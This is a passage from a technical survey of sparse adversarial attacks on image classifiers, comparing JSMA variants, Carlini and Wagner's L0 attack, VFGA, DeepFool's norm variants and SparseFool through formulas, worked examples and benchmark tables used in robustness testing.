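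JSMA's 87% success rate is lower than the 97% that Papernot and colleagues reported. Combey and colleagues attribute the gap to their network being better trained, with 99.5% test accuracy. On a second network with 98.9% test accuracy, JSMA reached 96.7%. A 0.6-point difference in test accuracy thus accompanied a difference of about ten points in attack success, which is a reason not to compare success rates across papers.

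Running the original JSMA on probabilities instead of logits may also give much of the gain from weighting, because probabilities already weight the classes by how likely they are. Combey and colleagues define their baseline on logits, and their targeted tests don't include the probability version. Their untargeted tests on a traffic-sign network include both. When the attacks altered 1% of the input values, JSMA succeeded on 65.9% of the images with logits and 75.3% with probabilities. Weighting raised the logit figure to 75.4% but the probability figure only to 77.1%. Adding the room term raised them to 78.6% and 80.1%.

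The choice of attack also affects how strong a defence appears. Combey and colleagues retrained the MNIST network with 20,000 digits altered by JSMA. JSMA then succeeded in 77.9% of attempts, and Taylor JSMA in 85.1%. Testing with JSMA alone would have overstated the defence's strength by about seven percentage points.

### Starting with every pixel and removing them

The attacks so far all add pixels to an unaltered image. Carlini and Wagner begin with a successful perturbation that may touch every pixel and take pixels away, a procedure that *Feature Squeezing* (2017) calls the opposite of JSMA. At its core is their L2 attack, which looks for a perturbation δ that minimises

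‖δ‖₂² + c × f(x + δ), where f = max(highest other logit − target's logit, 0).

The term f is zero once the target leads, and c sets how much reaching the target matters compared with keeping the change small. The L0 attack wraps this in a loop:

1. Allow every pixel to change.
2. Run the L2 attack on the allowed pixels, starting with a low c and doubling it after each failure until the attack succeeds or c passes a limit.
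3. If the attack fails at every c, return the last successful image.
4. Otherwise compute the gradient g of f at the altered image, and freeze the pixel with the smallest g_i × δ_i at its original value.
5. Return to step 2, starting from the solution just found.

The product in step 4 estimates how much each pixel's change contributes to the result. A pixel that changed by 0.8 where the gradient's size is 0.01 contributes about 0.008, and one that changed by 0.1 where it is 0.5 contributes 0.05. The attack would freeze the first pixel, although its change is eight times larger. After each freeze, the L2 attack can change all the remaining pixels more to make up for the frozen one.

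This adjustment is the main advantage over JSMA, which fixes each pixel's value as soon as the pixel is saturated. The loop is still greedy because it never unfreezes a pixel, so freezing the wrong one can make the final set of changed pixels larger than necessary.

For a random target on MNIST, Carlini and Wagner's L0 attack needed to change only about a third as many pixels as JSMA. It also found adversarial images in every case on defensively distilled networks, where JSMA's success depends on which version of JSMA is used. Because the L0 attack doesn't score pairs of pixels, it can handle large photographs, and Carlini and Wagner describe it as the first published attack that can cause targeted misclassification on ImageNet.

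The attack has remained useful for testing defences. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) applied it, unmodified, to a network protected by an image-preprocessing step. The attack changed a median of 14.8 pixels, compared with the 15 that Carlini and Wagner had found for an undefended model, so the defence added no measurable protection. The test was untargeted and ran 500 steps of gradient descent before each decision about which pixels to freeze.

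The attack's drawback is its running time. Combey and colleagues ran it alongside the JSMA variants on 1,000 test images from GTSRB, a set of 32 × 32 colour photographs of German traffic signs in 43 classes. All attacks were untargeted and could change at most 112 channel values.

| Attack | Success | Mean number of changes | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untargeted JSMA | 91.4% | 20.7 | 1.0 h |
| Untargeted Weighted JSMA | 95.3% | 17.6 | 13 min |
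| Untargeted Taylor JSMA | 96.9% | 15.9 | 11 min |
| Maximal JSMA | 98.4% | 19.0 | 2.1 h |
| Maximal Weighted JSMA | 99.4% | 15.5 | 1.8 h |
| Carlini and Wagner | 97.8% | 13.6 | 72 h |

Carlini and Wagner's attack changed about two fewer values than Maximal Weighted JSMA but took 41 times as long. The gap in changes was wider in targeted tests on 100 CIFAR-10 images, where Carlini and Wagner's attack averaged 25 changes with 99.9% success, compared with Taylor JSMA's average of 37 on the larger test set. In the targeted tests, the attack took about an hour and a half per image to reach all nine targets one by one, while the JSMA variants took 100 seconds. Both comparisons of changes are somewhat uncertain because Combey and colleagues do not say whether they used the default setting in Carlini and Wagner's code. That setting treats a pixel's three channels as one, which puts the attack at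 a disadvantage when channel values are counted.

Untargeted Taylor JSMA ran 5.5 times as fast as untargeted JSMA, but needing fewer rounds can explain only a factor of about 1.5, even with failed attacks included. The rest of the speed-up probably comes from differences in the code, since Combey and colleagues had to write their own version of the older attack. All of their variants still need the computationally demanding pair search, and they recommend using them only on small images.

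### Trying several sizes of change

In *Stochastic sparse adversarial attacks*, Césaire, Schott and colleagues (2020) selected single input entries instead of pairs so that they could attack ImageNet networks. Single-entry JSMA is fast enough to run on ImageNet but can fail. In one example on Inception-v3, an attack of this kind had barely changed the class probabilities after more than 3,000 rounds. Their Voting Folded Gaussian Attack (VFGA) succeeded on the same image in fewer than 400.

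In each round, the targeted form of VFGA selects the channel value with the largest (1 − x_i) × ∂P_t/∂x_i to brighten and the one with the lowest x_i × ∂P_t/∂x_i to darken. It draws ten sizes of change for each, applies each change separately, runs the network on the twenty resulting images and keeps the one with the highest target probability. It then excludes the changed value from later rounds. The untargeted form tries to minimize the probability of the true class instead.

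The sizes come from a folded Gaussian, meaning the absolute value of a draw from a bell curve centred on zero. The curve's standard deviation equals the distance the value can still move within its valid range, so about a third of the draws overshoot and are clipped to the full step that JSMA would take. With ten draws, the chance of at least one full step is 98%. VFGA therefore almost always tries the full step along with several smaller ones, and it chooses between them using the network's actual output. This guards against a derivative that is accurate only for small changes, though VFGA still uses the derivative to choose which values to try changing.

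The table gives results for untargeted attacks on 6,000 ImageNet images that each network classified correctly. Every attack succeeded on every image. The counts are of channel values. Sparse-RS is a black-box attack that uses random search and changes at most a fixed number k of pixels. The Brendel and Bethge attack uses gradients to follow the decision boundary towards the original image.

| Attack | Inception-v3, mean / median | VGG-16, mean / median | Network runs per image |
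|---|---|---|---|
| VFGA | 198 / 64 | 78 / 43 | 1,133 / 709 |
| SparseFool | 348 / 168 | 216 / 164 | 2,531 / 1,460 |
| Sparse-RS | 297 / 300 | 205 / 210 | 358 / 246, plus search for k |
| Brendel and Bethge | 44 / 37 | 39 / 25 | 5,602 / 3,416 |

VFGA beat SparseFool on every measure. The Brendel and Bethge attack found much smaller perturbations than VFGA but needed about five times as much computation. GreedyFool also needed fewer changes than VFGA on average, and it tries to make those changes hard to see.

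VFGA's advantage over Sparse-RS is less certain. Césaire and colleagues set Sparse-RS's pixel limit, k, high enough to fool the network on every image (100 pixels for Inception-v3 and 70 for VGG-16), and Sparse-RS uses nearly the whole limit even on easy images. It also changes whole pixels, so the table counts each one as up to three values. VFGA's mean of 198 values on Inception-v3 could correspond to between 66 and 198 pixels, which may be more or fewer than the Sparse-RS limit of 100. Its median of 64 values corresponds to at most 64 pixels, which is below that limit.

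With tight limits, however, Sparse-RS had a higher success rate than VFGA on a CIFAR-10 network, until the limit reached about 105 channel values, or 35 pixels. Sparse-RS would therefore do better in tests of robust accuracy at a small k. It also changed fewer values in targeted attacks on CIFAR-10, averaging 89 on one network against 641 for VFGA, or 154 when VFGA used 100 draws instead of 10. In targeted attacks on ImageNet, VFGA changed fewer values on Inception-v3 (2,149 against 2,899) and slightly more on VGG-16 (1,436 against 1,399).

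It is unclear how much of VFGA's performance comes from sampling. Choosing the direction clearly helps, since a version that could only brighten pixels needed 323 changes on Inception-v3 instead of 198. Doubling the draws on an untargeted CIFAR-10 test reduced the mean number of changes only from 17.0 to 16.8. A comparison with a version that uses the same selection rule but always takes the full step would settle the question, but the tables do not include one.

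### Attacks as interchangeable parts

Most of these papers introduce several changes at once, which makes it hard to tell which one helped. In *The Space of Adversarial Strategies*, Sheatsley, Hoak and colleagues (2022) split existing attacks into components and recombined them. They call the part that turns the model's derivatives into a direction the surface, and the part that moves the image the traveler. The surface uses one of four loss functions, one of three saliency-map settings and one of three norms. The traveler uses one of four optimizers, with or without a random start and with or without a change of variables that enforces the box constraint. These choices give 576 attacks, of which eight were already known.

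The saliency-map settings are JSMA's rule, the rule from DeepFool, and no map at all. DeepFool is an L2 attack that estimates the nearest decision boundary and steps towards it. If J_k,i is the derivative of class k's score with respect to input i, and y is the true class, the JSMA map becomes

|J_y,i| × Σ_{k≠y} J_k,i if the two factors' derivatives have opposite signs, and 0 otherwise.

This version has no target and scores single inputs instead of pairs, so it is not quite the original attack. DeepFool's map, in its L2 form, is

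|z_y − z_k| / ‖J_y − J_k‖₂² × (J_y,i − J_k,i),

where k is the class whose boundary appears closest. The fraction is the same for all inputs. The map therefore ranks inputs by how quickly they close the gap to a single rival, while JSMA's map adds up all the rivals.

On MNIST, Sheatsley and colleagues measured the share of pixels each L0 attack had to change to push the network's accuracy below 1%. JSMA needed 17%, about 133 pixels, and ranked roughly 30th of 192 attacks. The best attack needed 10%, about 78 pixels. It used the Adam optimizer without a saliency map, and its loss divided the margin by the gap between the highest and third-highest logits. These numbers are far above the JSMA averages given earlier, partly because pushing accuracy below 1% requires changing enough pixels to fool the network on nearly all the hard images.

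Sheatsley and colleagues conclude from this ranking that the saliency map limited JSMA's performance, since switching to DeepFool's map or to none was almost always better. Yet they later advise that on MNIST, under L0, attacks with JSMA's map are likely to outperform those with DeepFool's. The later advice is based on a different measure, which compares each attack's accuracy curve with the lowest accuracy that any attack achieved at each budget, and so favors attacks that do well across all budgets. This may explain the conflict, but the results do not clearly show which map is better.

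The case for using no saliency map is stronger. Across all datasets and norms, attacks without a map did better in 131 of the 187 statistically significant comparisons involving maps. On CIFAR-10 models trained to resist attacks, they beat attacks using JSMA's map in 79% of paired comparisons and those using DeepFool's in 74%. A random start, which often helps dense attacks, worked poorly under L0 because it changes many pixels before the search begins.

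Rankings of L0 attacks were similar across most of the seven datasets, which included network traffic and malware, but differed on CIFAR-10. The ranking on MNIST is therefore weak evidence of how the attacks would rank on colour photographs. The 576 attacks did not include Carlini and Wagner's elimination loop, so the comparison does not show whether removing pixels works better than adding them.

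## Turning DeepFool into a sparse attack

One of the saliency maps in that comparison came from the L2 attack DeepFool. JSMA uses derivatives to rank pixels and then changes the top-ranked ones by a fixed step, whereas DeepFool also calculates how large the change should be. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015) note in *DeepFool* that the same calculation works for other norms. With the L1 norm, each step changes a single entry, which could give a fast sparse attack, but the altered values often fall outside the valid range.

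### Stepping onto the nearest boundary

Let y be the class that the network predicts for the original image. For every other class k, DeepFool uses the gap between the two logits and the gradient that closes it:

m_k = z_y − z_k and g_k = ∇z_k − ∇z_y.

The attack then runs as follows:

1. Compute m_k and g_k at the current image for every class k other than y.
2. Treat each gap as linear in the input. The boundary between y and k then becomes a flat surface, or hyperplane, at a distance of m_k / ‖g_k‖₂.
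3. Pick the class with the smallest distance.
4. Add the shortest step onto its hyperplane, m_k × g_k / ‖g_k‖₂².
5. If the network still predicts y, return to step 1. Otherwise stop.

The final perturbation is the sum of the steps, multiplied by 1.02 because the steps often end on the boundary instead of beyond it.

The nearest boundary isn't always the one with the runner-up class. Suppose "cat" leads "dog" by 1.8 and "fox" by 3, and the gradients of these gaps have lengths of 2 and 6. The boundary with "dog" is then 0.9 away and the one with "fox" only 0.5, so DeepFool steps toward "fox". Multiplying all the logits by 100 would scale the gaps and gradients equally, so every step would stay the same. The large logits that defensive distillation produces therefore don't stall DeepFool, as long as it uses logits rather than probabilities.

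Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found that DeepFool usually needed fewer than three rounds. On one CIFAR-10 network, the perturbation's L2 norm averaged 2.3% of the image's, and the attack took 1.1 seconds per image on a laptop. An older optimisation method averaged 2.4% and took more than 50 seconds per image.

DeepFool is fast, but it can miss smaller perturbations that slower attacks find. Croce and Hein (2019), in *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack*, observe that DeepFool stops at the first misclassified image and that nothing pulls its later steps back towards the original. Their attack, FAB, projects both the current image and the original onto the hyperplane and moves to a point between the two projections. After each success, it moves a tenth of the way back to the original and continues searching. They compared the attacks at five L2 limits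 on each of six MNIST and CIFAR-10 models. Average robust accuracy was 56.1% under DeepFool and 35.6% under FAB with 100 restarts. In the worst case, DeepFool's figure was 91.4 points above that of the best attack, so a model that resists DeepFool may have little robustness to stronger attacks.

### The smallest step in each norm

To adapt DeepFool to another norm, one needs the smallest step r that closes a gap m when the gradient is g:

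minimise ‖r‖_p such that g · r = m.

Hölder's inequality gives a limit on what any step can achieve:

g · r ≤ ‖g‖_q × ‖r‖_p, where 1/p + 1/q = 1.

The norm with exponent q is the dual of the one with exponent p. L2 is its own dual, while L1 and L-infinity are duals of each other. Since g · r has to equal m, no step can be smaller than m / ‖g‖_q. The following steps reach that minimum:

| Norm to minimise | Smallest possible size | Step |
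|---|---|---|
| L2 | m / ‖g‖₂ | m × g / ‖g‖₂² |
| L-infinity | m / ‖g‖₁ | m / ‖g‖₁ on every entry with a nonzero gradient, in the direction of its sign |
| L1 | m / (largest absolute gradient) | m / g_j on the entry j with the largest absolute gradient, 0 elsewhere |

The L1 step is concentrated on the entry with the steepest gradient because a unit of change adds the same amount to the L1 norm whichever entry it is applied to, but closes more of the gap where |g_i| is larger. The L2 norm depends on the square of each change, so the smallest L2 step spreads the change across entries in proportion to the gradient. The L-infinity norm depends only on the largest change, so every entry with a nonzero gradient can move by that full amount without increasing the norm.

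Suppose the gradient is (4, 3, 0) and the gap is 1.2. The gradient's L2 norm is 5, its L1 norm is 7 and its largest entry is 4.

| Norm minimised | Step | Entries changed | L1 | L2 | L-infinity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L2 | (0.192, 0.144, 0) | 2 | 0.336 | 0.240 | 0.192 |
| L-infinity | (0.171, 0.171, 0) | 2 | 0.343 | 0.242 | 0.171 |
| L1 | (0.3, 0, 0) | 1 | 0.300 | 0.300 | 0.300 |

All three steps close the gap. The first, for example, gives 4 × 0.192 + 3 × 0.144 = 1.2.

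Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues give one formula for all Lp norms with finite p, in which entry i changes by m × |g_i|^(q−1) / ‖g‖_q^q in the direction of its gradient. The L1 step is the limit as q grows. In the example, the step at q = 10 is already (0.284, 0.021, 0). If two entries tie for the steepest gradient, the limit splits the change equally between them. A sparse attack should put the whole change on one of them, which gives the same L1 norm.

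The norm also affects which boundary is nearest. Suppose a second rival class has the same gap of 1.2 but a gradient of (3, 3, 3). Its boundary is closer than the first rival's in L2 (0.231 against 0.240) but further in L1 (0.4 against 0.3). An L1 version of DeepFool therefore has to use the dual norm both to choose the class and to compute the step.

For a linear classifier without a box constraint, the smallest of these distances over all classes is the exact minimum. For a network, Hein and Andriushchenko (2017) derive a guaranteed lower bound in *Formal Guarantees on the Robustness of a Classifier against Adversarial Manipulation* by replacing the gradient at the image with the steepest one nearby. If no gradient entry exceeds 6 anywhere within an L1 distance of 0.2, a gap of 1.2 cannot close with a total change below 0.2. In principle, such a bound also limits how sparse an attack can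 be. No value can change by more than 1, so an L1 bound of 2.5 would require at least three values to change. Hein and Andriushchenko calculated their bounds only for L2, on kernel methods and networks with one hidden layer.

### When the L1 step is also the sparsest

If the boundary is flat and the values are unbounded, changing any single entry with a nonzero gradient is enough to cross the boundary. The L1 step is then one of the sparsest solutions, and it makes the smallest change among them.

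With the box constraint, the smallest L1 change may not be the one that changes the fewest entries. Suppose the gradient and gap are the same as before, but the first value starts at 0.9 and the second at 0.2. The first can rise by only 0.1, which closes 0.4 of the gap. The smallest L1 change raises the first value by 0.1 and the second by 0.267, a total of 0.367 across two entries. Raising the second value alone by 0.4 also closes the gap and changes only one entry. Minimising L1 means changing the steepest entries first, while minimising L0 means starting with those that have the largest product of gradient and remaining room. The two methods agree if the steepest entry has enough room to close the gap by itself, or if all the entries have equal room, as the black pixels of an MNIST digit do when the attack brightens them.

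Colour images add another mismatch, because L1 counts a pixel's three channels separately. Suppose the gap is 9, one pixel has gradients of (3, 3, 3), and two others each have one useful channel with a gradient of 4. If each channel can change by at most 1, changing the first pixel alone closes the gap. The smallest L1 change alters the useful channel of each of the other two pixels by 1 and one channel of the first pixel by 1/3. This totals 2.33 over three pixels, compared with 3 on one pixel.

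On a curved boundary, repeated L1 steps can also add entries that turn out to be unnecessary. Consider a margin of

1.2 − 4u + 5u² − 3v,

where u and v are the changes to two entries, each with plenty of room. At the start, the gradient that closes the gap is (4, 3), so the first L1 step sets u to 0.3. The linear estimate puts the margin at zero, but the squared term leaves it at 0.45. At the new point the gradient is (1, 3), and the second step sets v to 0.15. The attack has now changed two entries by a total of 0.45. Setting v alone to 0.4 would also have reached the boundary, with one entry and a smaller total. By the time the attack discovers that the first entry's effect fades, it has already changed it, and like JSMA it never goes back.

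Such errors are more likely with L1 because its steps go further from the point where the attack measured the gradient. The Euclidean length of the L1 step is ‖g‖₂ / ‖g‖∞ times that of the L2 step. This ratio is 1.25 for the gradient (4, 3, 0), but it would be 388 for an ImageNet image whose 150,528 gradient entries all had the same size. Gradients of real networks are uneven, so their ratios are lower. Modas describes decision boundaries as only locally flat, and an L1 step can move the image out of the region where the flat approximation holds.

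### Values outside the valid range

Modas and colleagues tried the L1 version of DeepFool on VGG-16, an ImageNet network. The attack fooled the network on almost 100% of the images and changed 0.037% of the pixels on average, or about 19 of 50,176. If each step changed one channel value, as the formula implies, the attack took at least 19 steps on average, whereas the L2 version typically needs fewer than three.

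However, DeepFool's formulas contain no box constraint, and many of the altered values lay outside the 0 to 255 range that ordinary image files can store. When Modas and colleagues clipped the finished images to this range, the fooling rate fell to 13%. The 19 pixels are therefore not a usable estimate of how few pixels an attacker needs. Checking the smallest and largest values in an L1 attack's output before counting pixels would reveal this problem.

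By a rough calculation, the steps can go far out of range. In the original DeepFool tests on two other ImageNet networks, the L2 perturbations averaged 0.19% and 0.27% of the image's norm. If a typical pixel value is 0.5, the image's norm is about 194 and the perturbation's is about 0.4 to 0.5. If the L2 distance is 0.4 and the L1 step is 20 times as long, the attack would try to change one channel value by 8, although the valid range is only 1 wide. Clipping would remove at least seven-eighths of the step and, on the linear estimate, at least the same share of its effect. At this L2 distance, any ratio above 2.5 would push the value out of range wherever it started.

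Modas and colleagues tried clipping after every step, which could let the attack make up the loss in later rounds, but found no improvement. A likely reason is that the loop can get stuck. Suppose the steepest entry has reached 1 and its gradient still points upwards. The next step raises that entry again, and clipping puts it back to 1. The image has not changed, so the network returns the same gradients and the attack repeats the same step until it runs out of rounds. In the example with starting values of 0.9 and 0.2, an attack on a linear classifier would make no progress after the first step, with 0.8 of the gap still open and the second entry unchanged. SparseFool avoids this by excluding entries that have reached their limit.

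Clipping weakens L2 and L-infinity perturbations much less, because they spread the change over nearly every value. In the calculation above, the typical change per value is a quarter to a third of one step out of 255, so a value can leave the valid range only if it was already at or near its limit. If clipping removes 1% of the perturbation's effect, the final multiplication by 1.02 more than makes up for the loss. If clipping removes too much for the multiplication to make up, the next round starts from a slightly different image and can use all the values that were not clipped.

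This reasoning is weaker for MNIST, where most pixels are exactly black and clipping undoes any attempt to darken them. Perturbations are also larger on MNIST, with an average L2 norm of 20% of the image's on one network. Croce and Hein's FAB avoids clipping losses in the projection by finding the nearest point that is both on the hyperplane and inside the box. Their comparison with DeepFool does not show how much of FAB's advantage comes from this projection, because FAB also differs in several other ways.

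Before SparseFool, Hein and Andriushchenko had shown in 2017 how to solve the linearised problem exactly inside the box, in about the time it takes to sort the input values. In the two-value example, their method gives the valid L1 solution, 0.1 on the first entry and 0.267 on the second. Fixed-budget L1 attacks had a similar flaw. Enforcing the L1 limit first and clipping afterwards made them weaker, according to *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* (2023). *Mind the box* (2021) enforces both limits together.

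## SparseFool

Modas and colleagues introduced SparseFool in 2018 and published it in 2019. It avoids the clipping failure by keeping every value in range while it builds the perturbation. The attack first runs ordinary L2 DeepFool to find a nearby point on the decision boundary. A linear solver then looks for a sparse perturbation that also reaches the boundary. If the network still predicts the original class, the attack repeats both stages from the new image.

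### From a dense perturbation to a sparse one

Let x be the current image, y the class the network predicts for it, x_B the point where DeepFool stops and k the class predicted there. The attack measures how the gap between the two logits changes at x_B:

w = ∇z_k(x_B) − ∇z_y(x_B).

This vector is the boundary's normal, meaning that it points straight across the boundary. Modas derives it by approximating both logits linearly around x_B. Because DeepFool stops almost on the boundary, the two logits are nearly equal there and cancel out. The boundary then becomes the hyperplane of all points x′ for which

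w · (x′ − x_B) = 0,

and the solver has to close a gap of w · (x_B − x). It works as follows:

1. Among the entries not yet used, pick the one with the largest |w_j|.
2. Move it in the direction of w_j's sign by the remaining gap divided by |w_j|.
3. If the new value is out of range, set it to the nearest valid value.
4. Mark the entry as used. Stop if the image has reached the hyperplane, and otherwise return to step 1.

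In the running example, the normal is (4, 3, 0), the gap is 1.2, and the first two values start at 0.9 and 0.2. Closing the gap with the first entry alone would take a rise of 0.3, but that entry can rise only 0.1 before reaching the limit of 1, which closes 0.4 of the gap. The second entry closes the remaining 0.8 by rising 0.8 / 3 = 0.267. The resulting perturbation, (0.1, 0.267, 0), reaches the hyperplane and keeps every value within the valid range.

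Like Hein and Andriushchenko's method, the solver finds the smallest L1 change within the valid range, but that change does not always have the fewest nonzero entries.

DeepFool's perturbation can leave the valid range without harming the attack, because SparseFool uses the resulting point only to place the hyperplane and then discards it. In the example, DeepFool would raise the first value from 0.9 to 1.092. The solver needs no further runs of the network and uses each entry at most once, so DeepFool accounts for most of the computation.

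Because SparseFool relies on DeepFool, it also moves towards the class nearest in L2, which may not be the nearest in L1. With the two rival gradients from the previous section, (4, 3, 0) and (3, 3, 3), it would choose the second class, whose boundary is 0.4 away in L1, although the first class's is only 0.3 away. SparseFool can easily be made targeted by running DeepFool towards the chosen class in every round.

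### Why one round is often not enough

Modas and colleagues expected a single round to succeed, but it often failed. The solver assumes a flat boundary, and the sparsely perturbed image is usually much further from x_B than the original image was.

A surface with curvature κ in some direction departs from its tangent plane by about κt²/2 after a distance t in that direction. By the rough estimate in the previous section, DeepFool's L2 perturbation on an ImageNet photograph has a length of about 0.4. A sparse perturbation that changes 90 channel values by 0.5 each has a length of 4.7, which is about 12 times as long, so the boundary could depart from the plane by about 140 times as much.

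There is good evidence that decision boundaries are flat in most directions. Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues (2017), in *Classification regions of deep neural networks*, measured the curvature of two CIFAR-10 networks' decision boundaries at the points nearest to 1,000 images. The curvature was close to zero in the large majority of directions and clearly nonzero in a few, many of which were shared across images.

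However, adversarial perturbations tend to lie along the curved directions. Fawzi and colleagues projected perturbations onto the 200 directions in which the boundary was most consistently curved. The projection kept 60% to 64% of the length of DeepFool's perturbations, compared with 25% for random noise. Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026), in *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, found the same tendency in newer CIFAR-10 networks, where curvature was notably larger in subspaces built from adversarial perturbations than in random ones. Estimates based on the low average curvature would therefore understate SparseFool's error. Both studies used L2 perturbations, so the curvature along a sparse attack's path could differ.

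The curved margin from the previous section,

1.2 − 4u + 5u² − 3v,

shows both the benefit of measuring the normal at the boundary and the limits of doing so. L1 DeepFool measures the gradient at the start, gets (4, 3) and changes u first. L2 DeepFool reaches the boundary at about u = 0.221 and v = 0.187, where the squared term has reduced the slope for u from 4 to 1.79. SparseFool's normal is therefore (1.79, 3), and the solver correctly prefers v. The gap to the hyperplane is 0.955, so it raises v by 0.318.

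That falls short, because v has to reach 0.4 if u stays at zero. The margin is still 0.245, so a second round begins. DeepFool now finds a boundary point where u has barely moved and the slope with respect to u is still about 3.6, so the solver changes u. The attack therefore changes two entries when one would have been enough.

Each new round starts from the previous round's output. The solver can change any entry again, so it can correct the size or even the direction of an earlier change, but it has no step that restores an entry to its original value. Extra rounds therefore tend to increase the number of changed pixels.

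### Aiming past the boundary

To reduce the number of rounds, Modas and colleagues move the hyperplane further out. Instead of passing through x_B, it passes through

x + λ(x_B − x), with λ ≥ 1.

This multiplies the gap by λ. In the curved example, λ = 1.5 raises the gap from 0.955 to 1.43. The solver then raises v by 0.478 and crosses the boundary in one round, changing only one entry.

But a larger λ usually means changing more pixels. In the example with starting values of 0.9 and 0.2, λ = 3 would raise the gap from 1.2 to 3.6. The two useful entries can close only 0.4 + 2.4 = 2.8 of that gap before they reach their limits, so in a real image the solver would also have to change entries with smaller gradients.

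Modas and colleagues tested values of λ from 1 to 6 on 4,000 ImageNet images with Inception-v3. Values close to 1 gave the sparsest perturbations but fooled the network less often and took more rounds. Higher values converged faster, sometimes in one round, but changed more pixels. The plots span fooling rates from 75% to 100%, medians of 40 to 120 changed pixels, and averages of 4 to 14 rounds.

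Another curvature measurement is consistent with the need for λ. Paiton and colleagues found that the boundaries of ordinarily trained networks tend to bend away from the image. When a boundary bends this way, a step onto the flat hyperplane stops short of the true boundary, as in the curved example.

The solver stops at the hyperplane without checking the network's prediction along the way, so a successful perturbation may include unnecessary changes. Restoring the altered pixels one at a time, as suggested for JSMA, would remove some of these changes. A tester can also run the attack at several values of λ and keep the sparsest successful perturbation for each image.

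SparseFool's results also depend on the implementation. Torchattacks, a PyTorch library of attacks, runs SparseFool with λ = 3 and at most 10 rounds by default. The published algorithm starts each round from the latest image, but the Torchattacks solver starts from the original, so entries changed in a failed round can return to their original values. However, λ then multiplies the whole distance from the original image to DeepFool's latest point, including changes made in earlier rounds. After a failed round, the hyperplane can lie several times further out than before, which may add many pixels on difficult images. Test results should therefore state the implementation, λ and the round limit along with the pixel count.

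### Pixel counts on small images

Modas and colleagues compared SparseFool on MNIST and CIFAR-10 with JSMA and the one-pixel attack, an evolutionary search that uses only the network's outputs. They set λ to 1 on MNIST and 3 on CIFAR-10. For each attack, the table gives the median share of pixels changed in the images that fooled the network, the equivalent number of pixels, and the average time per image on a GTX Titan X graphics card.

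| Network | Attack | Fooling rate | Pixels changed | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet, MNIST | SparseFool | 99.93% | 1.66% (13) | 0.14 s |
| | JSMA | 95.73% | 4.85% (38) | 0.66 s |
| | One-pixel | 100% | 9.43% (74) | 310.2 s |
| VGG-19, CIFAR-10 | SparseFool | 100% | 1.07% (11) | 0.34 s |
| | JSMA | 98.12% | 2.25% (23) | 6.28 s |
| | One-pixel | 100% | 0.15% (1.5) | 102.7 s |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | SparseFool | 100% | 1.27% (13) | 0.69 s |
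| | JSMA | 100% | 3.91% (40) | 8.73 s |
| | One-pixel | 100% | 0.2% (2) | 167.4 s |

The CIFAR-10 percentages appear to be shares of pixels, even though the solver changes one channel value at a time. After rounding, the four SparseFool and JSMA percentages correspond to 11, 13, 23 and 40 of 1,024 pixels. If they were shares of the 3,072 channel values, the counts would be 33, 39, 69 and 120. All four are multiples of three, which would happen by chance only about once in 81 times.

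SparseFool searches over individual channel values but reports the number of pixels changed. The solver does not favor changing a second channel of a pixel it has already changed, even though doing so would not add to the pixel count. *A Versatile Framework for Designing Group-Sparse Adversarial Attacks* (2025) compares attacks that select single values with attacks that select whole pixels, and finds that the former change fewer values and the latter change fewer pixels.

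Based on the table, JSMA changed 2.9 times as many pixels as SparseFool on MNIST, and 2.1 and 3.1 times as many on the two CIFAR-10 networks. The paper's text gives a single factor of 2.4 for CIFAR-10, slightly below the average of the two ratios.

Much of this gap may come from the way Modas and colleagues adapted JSMA. Since JSMA needs a target class, they gave it a random one and counted any change of label as a success. The loose success rule helps JSMA, but the random target can make it change more pixels than necessary. In Carlini and Wagner's MNIST tests, JSMA changed more than twice as many pixels for a random target as for the easiest one.

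Better untargeted versions of JSMA come much closer to SparseFool's pixel counts. On MNIST, Wiyatno and Xu's Maximal JSMA changed an average of 14.1 pixels, compared with SparseFool's median of 13. On CIFAR-10, their JSMA runs with the easiest target changed an average of 15.5 channel values, or at most about 15 pixels, compared with SparseFool's medians of 11 and 13. The attacks can't be ranked from these results, which come from different networks and mix means with medians, but a threefold advantage for SparseFool looks doubtful.

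SparseFool's speed advantage is easier to explain, because JSMA searches over pairs of values and SparseFool does not. CIFAR-10 images have about 15 times as many pairs as MNIST images, and JSMA took 10 to 13 times as long on CIFAR-10 as on MNIST. SparseFool took 2 to 5 times as long. SparseFool was 13 to 18 times as fast as JSMA on CIFAR-10, but the exact ratio depends on the code, and Carlini and Wagner had sped up another JSMA implementation by a factor of 50.

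The one-pixel attack gives the more informative comparison on CIFAR-10. It ran on only 100 images because it is slow, but it succeeded on all of them with a median of 1.5 or 2 pixels. SparseFool needed about seven times as many, so its counts are well above the true minimum. Modas and colleagues attribute the difference to using the L1 solution to a linearised problem, which is often not the sparsest solution and is most accurate when the image is already close to the boundary. Setting λ to 3 probably also added pixels.

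On MNIST the order reverses, with 74 pixels for the one-pixel attack and 13 for SparseFool. The testers first allowed the one-pixel attack one pixel, then raised the limit until it succeeded. Its high median therefore shows that the search often missed sparser solutions, and is a poor measure of the network's robustness. SparseFool was also over 2,000 times as fast on MNIST and 240 to 300 times as fast on CIFAR-10. SparseFool is suitable for a quick first test of a model, but *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* calls Sparse-PGD the strongest white-box attack for a fixed pixel budget.

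### Pixel counts on ImageNet

Neither of the other attacks was practical on ImageNet, so Modas and colleagues compared SparseFool with random changes. In each colour channel, they randomly picked as many values as SparseFool typically changed there and set each to 0 or 255. The table shows results on 4,000 images. SparseFool fooled every network on every image.

| Network | Accuracy | Pixels changed, median | Pixels at 224 × 224 | Time | Random control's fooling rate |
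|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 71.59% | 0.18% | 90 | 5.09 s | 18.2% |
| ResNet-101 | 77.37% | 0.23% | 115 | 8.07 s | 13.2% |
| DenseNet-161 | 77.65% | 0.29% | 146 | 10.07 s | 14.5% |
| Inception-v3 | 77.45% | 0.14% | 70 | 4.94 s | 9.6% |

The count for Inception-v3 depends on the image size. The network often takes images of 299 × 299 pixels, and 0.14% of that would be 125 pixels. The plot of λ for the same network stops at 120, so 70 is more likely.

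Keeping pixel values within the valid range required changing more pixels. On VGG-16, SparseFool changed nearly five times as many as L1 DeepFool, which changed about 19 but produced invalid values.

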